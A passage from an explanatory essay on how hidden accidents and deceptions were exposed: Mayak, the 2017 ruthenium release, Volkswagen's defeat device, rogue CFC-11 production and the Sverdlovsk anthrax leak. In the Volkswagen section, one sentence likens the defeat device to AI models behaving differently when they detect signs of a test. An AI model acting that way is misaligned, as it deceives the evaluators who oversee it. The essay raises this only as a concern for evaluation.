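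In a 1979 review in *Science*, W. Stratton and colleagues found Medvedev's argument unpersuasive, according to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). They thought it very unlikely that a waste tank had exploded. Their scepticism was understandable, since Medvedev had not worked at Mayak and had no documents from there.

Another former Soviet citizen, Lev Tumerman, had seen part of the damage. According to *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979), he came to a highly radioactive restricted zone 20 to 30 kilometres long while driving from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk in 1961. Tumerman distinguished what he saw from what local people told him. They said that a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym had exploded, but nobody knew what kind of explosion it was. His sighting of the zone was external detection, while the story of the explosion was hearsay from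 people whose own sources were unknown.

Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, then working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested these accounts against the Soviet ecological literature. Their second paper, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), reported that the literature appeared to confirm the accident. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, they concluded that a major airborne release had occurred within 50 kilometres of the city of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958. Mayak is well within that radius, and their date was only a few months late, although they had never visited the area and had no samples from it.

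Western experts still disagreed about the cause, as they later did over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a 1982 American report, accepted that a contaminated area existed but blamed it on general Soviet carelessness rather than a waste accident. Even on the day Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet news agency Tass called it the first ever at a Soviet nuclear power plant. The Mayak explosion did not contradict this claim, because the waste tank was not part of a power plant. The Soviet government finally acknowledged the explosion in 1989, almost 32 years later.

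Suppose all 10,180 evacuees knew the secret, and the 19 years until Medvedev wrote about it were the median time for such a secret to come out. Grimes's formula then gives each of them a chance of just under 4 in a million a year of revealing it, about the same as his two lowest estimates. The agreement may be a coincidence, because many evacuees probably didn't know why they had to move, and the figure leaves out everyone who worked at Mayak. But the long silence suggests that thousands of people can know about a disaster for many years without the outside world hearing a convincing account of it.

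### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106 in the air. The laboratory belonged to a network that European countries had set up after Chernobyl, and within days 27 other countries had also detected the isotope, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The highest concentrations were harmless, at about 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). By the figures of France's radiation protection institute, IRSN (2018), a person who breathed nearly seven times that concentration for a year would receive half the annual dose limit for the public.

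The 2017 cloud contained almost nothing radioactive except ruthenium. A damaged reactor releases many elements at once, and after Chernobyl in 1986, Swedish filters had collected about 40 radioactive isotopes. Ruthenium on its own suggested that the source was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and separate its elements.

IRSN located the source by a more elaborate version of the wind calculations of 1986. It covered a map of Europe and western Russia with a grid of 720 possible sources. For each of them it looked for the daily release rates that best explained the measurements, by minimising

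J(σ) = ‖μ − Hσ‖² + λ²‖σ‖².

In this formula, μ is the list of measured concentrations and σ is the list of daily release rates. H is a table, calculated with a weather model, of the concentration expected in each measurement for each unit of ruthenium released. ‖μ − Hσ‖² is the mismatch between the predicted and measured concentrations, and λ²‖σ‖² penalises very large releases.

IRSN used 368 measurements from 161 stations. Some stations had detected nothing, which helped rule out places from which a release would have reached them. When IRSN placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40 per cent of the predicted concentrations were within a factor of two of the measured ones, compared with fewer than 20 per cent for sources in western Europe or Siberia. Scientists have used similar methods to trace emissions of the banned gas CFC-11.

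In 2019 a much larger group, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, brought together 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of material that had settled on the ground. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, they concluded that the release came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly at Mayak. Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, had suggested that the release might have come from Romania, which had recorded some of the highest concentrations. But readings taken several times a day at Romanian stations showed a short-lived plume crossing the country from east to west.

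Some stations also detected traces of ruthenium-103, which scientists could use to estimate how long the fuel had been out of the reactor. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106, so by the formula given earlier the ratio of ruthenium-106 to ruthenium-103 doubles about every 44 days. IRSN found that ruthenium-106 was about 4,000 times as radioactive as ruthenium-103. Reaching that ratio would take about 17 months if the two were equally radioactive when the fuel left the reactor, or about 20 months if ruthenium-103 was three times as radioactive at first. Masson and colleagues estimated that the plant had reprocessed the fuel within two years of its leaving the reactor. Georg Steinhauser told Physics Today that most plants wait at least four years, by which time the ratio would be in the billions and the ruthenium-103 would be undetectable.

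This dating depends on how long the fuel had been in the reactor, which outsiders didn't know. Fuel that had spent only a short time there, as fuel for making weapons-grade plutonium does, would look younger than it was. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, addressed the problem by measuring stable isotopes of ruthenium, whose proportions do not change over time. They compared a Vienna air filter from the week of the cloud with four from other times. The four had natural isotope ratios, but some ratios in the filter from that week differed by tens of per cent. They matched a mixture of some natural ruthenium and ruthenium from fully used fuel from the VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one version of this reactor.

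The age of the fuel also suggested a reason for the accident. Mayak had agreed to make a powerful source of cerium-144 for SOX, a physics experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so the plant needed unusually fresh fuel, which is more radioactive and dangerous to handle. In December 2017 the leaders of SOX told their collaborators, in an email seen by a *Science News* journalist, that "unexpected problems occurred" during purification at Mayak. The physicists cancelled the experiment two months later because Mayak could not supply what they needed.

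The email is the closest thing to insider evidence in the case, but it came from Mayak's customers. The problems mentioned in it may not have involved a leak, because a plant can fail to purify cerium without releasing ruthenium.

### Russia's response to the ruthenium findings

In mid-October 2017 Rosatom stated that samples from Russia, including the southern Urals, contained no ruthenium-106 except in Saint Petersburg. In November another state body, Russia's weather service, contradicted this by publishing its own stations' measurements. It confirmed "extremely high" concentrations in several parts of the country, according to Scroll.in's *Russia admits big spike in radioactivity around the Urals*. The service's figures, which IRSN reproduced, included about 340 becquerels per square metre at Metlino, close to Mayak, compared with 78 in Kraków and 20 in Stockholm.

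Mayak had said that it did not extract ruthenium-106 or carry out any operation that could release it. In December, however, Yuri Mokrov, an adviser to its director, acknowledged that the plant routinely processed the isotope but said that its emissions were insignificant, according to the Associated Press. Bellona (2017), an environmental group, called this a small step towards admitting that the ruthenium could have come from Mayak.

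A Russian panel argued that the source could not have been on the ground, because nobody had detected ruthenium along the 2,000 kilometres between the Urals and Russia's western border, according to the Associated Press' *Russia claims radioactivity spike not due to nuclear plant* (2017). The weather service's figures weaken this argument, because they include deposits at Bugulma, about 500 kilometres west of Mayak, and at Morozovsk, in south-western Russia near the Ukrainian border. The alternative explanation was that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere, but international officials confirmed that no object with such a power source had re-entered at the time.

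The strongest Russian objection is that measurements showed little soil contamination around Mayak, according to Leonid Bolshov, who chaired an international commission convened by the Russian Academy of Sciences. An inspector from the Russian nuclear regulator also told the commission that a visit in November 2017 had found no anomalies from the month before. But four places within 20 kilometres of Mayak had high concentrations in the last week of September. A French organisation later took eight soil samples near the plant's restricted zone, and only one, from the likely path of the plume, contained significant ruthenium. These results fit a narrow plume, which would miss much of the surrounding land, but they are too few to settle how the release happened.

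The commission met in January and April 2018. Jean-Luc Lachaume, who presented the French findings, told Physics Today that all the commission's foreign members thought the source was probably in the Mayak region and that the Russian members disagreed. After Masson and colleagues published their study, Rosatom still denied that any accident had occurred, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, August 2025) still described the release as undeclared. No Russian official or Mayak employee appears to have confirmed it publicly since.

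The Soviet government had stronger reasons to admit the Chernobyl accident than Russia had to accept responsibility for the ruthenium cloud. The Chernobyl reactor was still burning, satellites could photograph it, and other countries needed information to protect their citizens. By the time anyone asked about the ruthenium, the cloud was dispersing without having hurt anyone in Europe, and inspectors could not visit the plant without Russia's permission. When a trace crosses a border, the organisation responsible can no longer keep the event secret, but it can still deny being the source.

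Attribution can also fail for lack of evidence. In January 2026 Finland detected low concentrations of radioactive substances in the air but could not identify their source, according to UNN's *Finland detects radioactive substances in the air, but with no health threat*.

Because of Russia's denial, the ruthenium release has no official severity rating. The IAEA rates nuclear accidents on a scale from 1 to 7, but only after the country concerned has reported one. Lachaume thought the release probably deserved a 4 or 5, and Hopp and colleagues called it probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing.

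## Measurements that caught cheating: Volkswagen and the banned gas CFC-11

Volkswagen's diesel cars and the factories that kept using the banned gas CFC-11 routinely polluted the air, and official checks missed both. The cars passed their laboratory tests, and governments reported almost no CFC-11 production. Researchers uncovered both deceptions by measuring pollution where the cheats could not control the result.

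### How a defeat device recognises a test

Before a car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must show that its exhaust meets federal limits. In the test, the car runs on rollers, called a dynamometer, while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also lets software in the engine's computer detect that a test is under way.

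Volkswagen admitted using such software in the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. If the car's behaviour matched a standard test schedule, the engine ran in a "dyno" mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that cause smog and respiratory disease. On the road, the engine ran in another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel is a good clue because a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

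The clean mode had drawbacks that made Volkswagen unwilling to use it all the time. In 2012 parts failed in some of the American cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They decided to start every car in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added the steering-wheel check, which a supervisor approved in April 2013. In the larger 3.0-litre cars, cleaning the exhaust properly used more AdBlue, a urea solution. That would have required either a bigger tank, leaving less room in the boot, or more frequent services.

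US law defines a defeat device as one that makes a car's emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The law makes exceptions if the official test substantially covers those conditions, the car needs the device to prevent damage or an accident, or the device only helps the engine start. A car without a defeat device may therefore still pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, because it has a fault or because its manufacturer has a lawful reason for the difference.

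A portable instrument measures a car's exhaust while someone drives on ordinary roads, so the steering wheel turns, the speed follows the traffic and the software selects road mode. But portable equipment was too cumbersome for routine inspections. Daniel Carder, who led the team that tested the Volkswagens, said that two people needed eight hours to install it in a car (Kimball, 2015, *The research team that caught Volkswagen*). Nobody had yet reported such road measurements for diesel cars in the United States. Recognizable standard tests are also a problem for evaluating AI models, which may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

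### The West Virginia tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. Kell (2015), in *Here's who figured out Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests*, reports that the ICCT had no cause for suspicion. Carder's team at West Virginia University also expected low emissions, because the controls on heavier diesel vehicles had performed well in its earlier tests.

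Mary Nichols, who headed the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, gave a different account. According to *EU officials were VW whistleblowers* (2015), she told a German weekly that European officials had informed the ICCT about possible cheating. Both accounts could be true if the officials passed on a general suspicion about European cars. The weekly also reported that a Volkswagen supplier had told the European Commission about the cheating in 2011. If so, the Commission received a warning from someone with inside knowledge four years before the exposure and did not act.

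The university proposed a programme costing about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000. It planned to test near its campus and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California because it could find suitable cars there. The move also gave the team access to the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, so it could compare laboratory results for the two Volkswagens with its road measurements.

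Between March and May 2013 the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The five road routes covered motorway driving, three city centres and the hills outside Los Angeles. One included part of the route that engineers had used to develop the official test schedule in the 1970s, which made it harder to blame high readings on unusual driving. The team also drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

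The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.044 grams per kilometre. Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory, according to Carder and colleagues, but exceeded the limit on the road. WVU Today, the university's news service, gives their road emissions as the following multiples of the limit.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road | Road emissions compared with laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
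| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit | 30 to 70 times as high |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.36 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | 14 to 55 times as high |

The team could rule out several innocent explanations. It had run the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat to check its readings. The BMW, which had no laboratory test, performed as expected on the road. The Volkswagens' diagnostic systems showed no fault. Carder told Kimball that the emission controls were clearly inactive when they should have been working, but the team could not tell whether the cause was manipulation or a technical failure.

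### Sixteen months of explanations

The researchers presented their data at a workshop on 30 March 2014 and delivered their final report on 15 May. Volkswagen employees had learned of the results by then. On 2 April Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, wrote to a colleague: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The email appears in FBI agent Dinsmore's affidavit in *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt* (2016). In May Schmidt sent the head of the American subsidiary a document estimating penalties of up to $37,500 per car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or as much as $22.5 billion. It noted that the company would have to explain the difference between road and laboratory results, and added "Intent=penalty!"

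Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate. According to the Qatar Tribune, Volkswagen told the California Air Resources Board that its testing was wrong, that the outside air pressure had distorted the results and that the routes were inconsistent. The regulators could check each of these explanations. Stanley Young, the board's spokesman, said that staff went to the laboratory to try to fix the problem themselves and kept finding the same result (Kim and Kerley, 2015, *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*).

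Alberto Ayala, the board's deputy executive officer, trusted Volkswagen's engineers as colleagues and at first believed that the problem was technical, according to Handelsblatt (2016). An earlier case might have made the regulators more suspicious. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued Volkswagen in 1974 over defeat devices in four of its 1973 models, and the company settled for $120,000.

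In a conference call on 1 October 2014, Volkswagen offered to recall the cars and update their software. The regulators accepted its assurances and let the 2015 models go on sale. Volkswagen announced the recall in December and eventually updated 280,000 cars. It presented the new software as an improvement, but according to the statement of facts, an update from around 2014 also used the steering wheel's position to help the defeat device recognise tests more precisely.

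In May 2015 the California Air Resources Board tested some of the recalled cars. John German of the ICCT said in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that their emissions had fallen but still exceeded the limit. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models, so Volkswagen could no longer keep selling cars while it argued about the readings.

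On 27 July employees briefed senior managers in Germany. A slide prepared for an earlier meeting listed "Indictment?" as a possible consequence if Volkswagen had no explanation for its older engines. According to Dinsmore, employees assured the managers that the regulators did not know about the device, and the managers authorised them to keep concealing it. *How VW Paid $25 Billion for 'Dieselgate' — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018) reports that prosecutors and Schmidt's lawyers both placed the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, at the briefing. Winterkorn resigned in September 2015 and denied being aware of any wrongdoing on his part.

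Schmidt met one California official on 5 August and phoned a second two days later, blaming "irregularities" and "abnormalities". According to the US Department of Justice, he admitted when he later pleaded guilty that management had told him to seek approval for the new cars without disclosing the cheating.

### The employee who ignored the script

Volkswagen's next meeting with the California Air Resources Board was on 19 August, and supervisors approved a script for it that kept the device secret. On 17 August Schmidt wrote that another manager had said one engineer should stay away "so he would not have to consciously lie". The affidavit calls this engineer Cooperating Witness 1.

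The witness attended the meeting anyway and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Both the affidavit and the statement of facts record that this disclosure went against direct instructions. The affidavit relies partly on the witness, whom prosecutors had agreed not to charge in the United States. But Dinsmore also cites documents and other witnesses, and Volkswagen accepted the account in its plea, though it had strong reason to dispute it if it was false.

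The engineer's identity is less certain. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) reports that the journalist Jack Ewing identified the witness as Stuart Johnson. Ayala confirmed that Johnson was the first to reveal the software to the board, in a conversation several days before a scheduled conference. But Johnson was Schmidt's deputy in the American office, while the witness, according to the affidavit, worked in the engine development department. Two employees may have spoken separately, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

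On 3 September a Volkswagen manager formally admitted the defeat device to the regulators, but falsely implied that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September, in a notice accusing Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. This was about 16 months after the West Virginia report and six to seven years after the first cars went on sale.

The Volkswagen case includes external detection, insider disclosure and self-disclosure, in that order. The insider spoke 15 days before the company did, but outsiders had been asking questions for more than a year. Other employees had known much longer. Some objected within the company in 2006 and again after the hardware failures of 2012, but supervisors overruled them. At a November 2006 meeting, one supervisor approved the device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

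By 2018 prosecutors had identified more than 40 people involved, according to Parloff. If 40 people had known from May 2006 onward, they would have kept the secret for about 310 person-years before Volkswagen learned of the test results in March 2014. Over the next 17 months, or about 57 person-years, one of them told the regulators. One disclosure is too few to estimate a rate, and fewer people probably knew in the early years. But the sequence fits the earlier model, in which outside suspicion makes insiders more likely to talk.

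### What the regulators could prove without insiders

Before the August meeting, outsiders had shown that Volkswagen's cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and that a recall had not fixed the problem. The company's explanations had failed one after another. This was strong circumstantial evidence of a defeat device. German told the Ann Arbor Observer how the software switched between two sets of engine settings, but the ICCT's researchers had only been able to ask why emissions were so high, and it was the regulators who got an answer.

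Evidence of intent came from inside the company, since exhaust measurements could not show what the engineers knew or why they designed the software. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in its existing form for the American cars. According to the US Department of Justice, another engineer, James Liang, admitted that he and others had designed the software after realising that they could not build an engine that met the stricter American limits.

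Volkswagen employees tried to destroy some of this evidence. In late August 2015, as the company prepared to confess, one of its lawyers told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check their files. Several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many. A regulator with only exhaust readings could not have known what was missing.

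In March 2015 Audi employees assured the California Air Resources Board that cars with the larger 3.0-litre engine did not have the same problem, and the board approved them for sale the next day. After Volkswagen's admission in September, the board added new screening tests for defeat devices to its standard tests. In a letter to the company on 2 November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) listed an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg among the cars it had examined. The EPA issued a second notice that day.

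Volkswagen denied that the larger engines contained forbidden software, but Audi admitted 17 days later that they did. The cheating on the smaller engine was exposed 16 months after the West Virginia report, whereas regulators accused Volkswagen over the larger engines only two months after the first admission. By then they knew from the insider's disclosure and the company's confession what kind of cheating to look for, and they had little reason to believe the company's denials.

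The exposure may have encouraged others to speak. At the end of October 2015, an engineer at Volkswagen's headquarters told superiors about alleged deception over carbon dioxide emissions, according to the newspaper Bild, cited by Fortune (2015).

Somebody must also have the power and the will to pursue a measurement. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, European authorities received the same information as the Americans but did not investigate. Volkswagen had sold about 8 million of the affected cars in the European Union and about 580,000 in the United States. Carmakers in Europe could choose which national authority certified their cars, and they paid that authority directly. High road emissions were also common among European diesels, so a high reading was less surprising there.

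### How air samples showed that somebody was making CFC-11

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, to make insulating foam. It carries chlorine into the stratosphere, where the chlorine destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production of CFCs by 2010, and they reported making almost no CFC-11 from 2006 on. Old foam still contained large amounts, so scientists expected emissions to continue but gradually decline.

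The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air at remote sites around the world to track the recovery of the ozone layer. NOAA scientists and their co-authors reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the change.

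To calculate emissions from such samples, scientists need to know how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. In its simplest form the calculation is

E = ΔB + B/τ,

where E is the amount emitted in a year, B is the amount already in the air, ΔB is the change in that amount over the year, and τ is the average time a molecule survives, about 57.5 years for CFC-11.

Between 2002 and 2012 the average concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was about 247 parts per trillion. Natural destruction would have removed about 4.3 parts per trillion a year, but the concentration fell by only 2.1 a year. Emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere is roughly 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11, so the world was emitting about 53,000 tonnes a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year. The same method gives emissions of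 about 72,000 tonnes a year for that period.

Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed model that divided the atmosphere into sections, and estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but the scientists noticed the problem because they had a forecast of how fast it should fall.

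A slower decline could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, and winds in the stratosphere had changed. The scientists tested this in three-dimensional computer models and concluded that the changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Most CFC-11 enters the air in the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to cross the equator, so extra emissions there increase the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. That difference had grown by 50 per cent, and in the models it grew only if emissions rose.

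Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, air reaching the observatory often carries HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Their concentrations had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Back-trajectories, the kind of wind calculation that Swedish scientists used after Chernobyl, also traced the air to eastern Asia.

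Old foam and equipment could account for the extra gas only if they were leaking about twice as large a share of their CFC-11 each year as they had 15 years earlier. If demolition were releasing it, emissions should have risen first in the developed countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also create CFC-11 accidentally while making other chemicals, but probably only in small amounts, most of which they would capture. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 in breach of the treaty. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the work, called it "rogue production", according to the Associated Press (2018).

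### From eastern Asia to foam factories

In July 2018, two months after NOAA's scientists published their results, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, released the report *Blowing It*. EIA investigators had contacted companies in China that made insulating foam or supplied the chemicals for it. Representatives of 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that their companies used CFC-11, because it was cheaper than its legal replacements and they considered it more effective.

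These admissions are hard to classify. The people who made them knew about the banned gas from their work in the trade, so they provided inside information. But they were answering questions about their business, not trying to expose wrongdoing. Their evidence was also limited, because a foam maker who admits using CFC-11 may not know who produced it or how much other factories use.

Air samples provided a better measure of the scale. Matt Rigby, a co-author of the NOAA study, had described the slower decline as surprising in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations are close enough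 to China to record a sharp rise in pollution when the wind blows from there. Air reaching remote observatories such as Mauna Loa has mixed for much longer, which blurs these rises.

The scientists used the height and timing of the peaks, along with models of the wind, to work out which regions had emitted the gas. They estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest could have come from elsewhere, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

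Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues calculated that the world emitted about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 18,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and close to the average before the rise. In 2021, Park and colleagues also reported that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. Air samples cannot show why factories stopped using the gas, but the timing suggests that the exposure and the Chinese enforcement that followed made a large difference.

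### Finding the source and proving intent

Volkswagen could control how its cars behaved in the official test, and CFC-11 producers could omit their output from official reports, but neither could control measurements made on public roads or at remote observatories. The scientists did not need to suspect fraud to discover it, because they were checking whether diesels marketed as clean and the treaty banning CFC-11 were working as expected.

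The difficult step was different in each case. The West Virginia team knew which company had made the cars it tested, but a high reading could have been a fault. Proving deliberate deception took software, emails and testimony from inside Volkswagen. With CFC-11, thousands of tonnes of new production would have been hard to explain as an accident, but the factories were difficult to find because air from many places had mixed before it reached NOAA's instruments. People in the trade could help find them by confirming what they put in their foam, without producing a secret memorandum.

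## Sverdlovsk: an anthrax leak pieced together over 15 years

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. They killed at least 66 people. The evidence stayed in a city that few foreigners could enter, whereas CFC-11 from Chinese factories drifted to measuring stations in other countries. People abroad suspected the laboratory within a year, but scientists did not prove that it was the source until 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

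### The outbreak and the official explanation

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling spores. Infection from meat or inhaled spores is usually fatal without treatment. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the first patients in Sverdlovsk fell ill on 4 April and that laboratory tests confirmed anthrax a week later. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the worst-affected district, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 47,000 people.

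The authorities told residents about the anthrax but blamed it on meat. Newspapers and posters warned against meat that no vet had inspected, and officials at checkpoints burned any they found in vehicles coming from the south. The explanation was believable because anthrax was killing livestock south of the city and had been present in the region since before 1917. Meanwhile, the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital and public health records.

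Some of the officials who repeated the meat story may have believed it. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated the outbreak for more than a decade, says he suspects that people at the laboratory first lied to their own superiors. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, came to believe that the KGB and the military had lied to him.

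### Rumours, émigrés and old satellite images

The first published account of the leak named the wrong city. In early October 1979 *Possev*, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, reported that thousands of people had died in Novosibirsk after bacteria escaped from a secret research site. In January 1980 it published a more detailed report about Sverdlovsk. The anonymous author, who had pieced the story together from rumours, wrote that an explosion at a military settlement in early April had released a cloud of anthrax, that the first victims had died on 4 April, and that about a thousand people had died in all. According to Medvedev (1980), *Possev* also reported that a north wind had carried the cloud over the village of Kashino. The death toll was far too high, but the disease, the wind direction and the village were right.

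US intelligence agencies were hearing similar rumours. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarises 32 declassified documents on the case. On 15 October 1979 the CIA reported a Soviet émigré's story that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people in May, but it considered the evidence insufficient. Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency added reports of a military quarantine but was just as cautious.

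As more reports emerged, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the military site that housed the laboratory, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Satellites had photographed part of the response at the time, but nobody recognised its importance until the émigrés gave their accounts.

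Most of the medical information was second-hand. One source was a physician who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel. Meselson told Statecraft that the physician had friends among the city's doctors and believed the victims had inhaled the spores, but had not treated any of them. In July 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency recorded a similar story from two dentists, who had also heard it from doctors.

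By March 1980 the agencies had firmly attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military facility. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* also judged that more anthrax had escaped than peaceful research would need. The quantity mattered because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits small amounts for purposes such as vaccine research but bans weapons. All the agencies except the State Department thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but found too little evidence of current production.

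The United States asked Moscow for an explanation on 17 March. Three days later the Soviet Foreign Ministry acknowledged an outbreak of intestinal anthrax, blamed meat that sellers had kept from veterinary inspection, and denied there had been any quarantine, according to the U.S. Embassy's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). The Soviet government had now publicly disclosed the outbreak under pressure, but it was still concealing the cause.

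### Why Meselson doubted the intelligence

In early 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, a Harvard professor who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, he believes he saw everything the agency's own specialist saw, including reports from human sources.

His main difficulty was that new cases had appeared for six weeks, while textbooks gave inhalation anthrax an incubation period of about a week at most. A cloud would have passed in hours, whereas infected meat could sit in refrigerators and go on making people ill. Medvedev made much the same argument in July 1980. He thought meat, wool or a laboratory accident could have caused the outbreak, but saw no evidence of a weapon. He also showed that several apparently separate press reports all came from *Possev* and so did not confirm one another.

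The intelligence agencies explained the timing by suggesting that the first victims had inhaled spores and later ones had eaten meat from animals that the cloud infected. Meselson objected that the agencies' sources had described no cases of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt how much those sources knew. Donald Ellis, an American physicist, had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 without noticing an outbreak. This was weak evidence, since the Soviet government admitted in 1980 that an outbreak had occurred.

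Neither side had good evidence of how the victims had caught the disease. The satellite images and intercepts suggested a serious accident at Compound 19, but they could not show whether the victims had inhaled anthrax. The Soviet explanation accounted for the timing and the dead livestock, but outsiders had no medical records to check it against. Meselson found an important clue in 1980, when he looked up the villages named in a Soviet veterinary journal and noticed that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought a road might explain it.

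### The Soviet physicians persuade some Americans

In August 1986 Meselson met four physicians in Moscow who had worked on the outbreak. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, went to Moscow that October with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay and judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true". He still wanted the United States to press for answers about secret military work, but he thought it should stop treating the epidemic as important evidence of that work.

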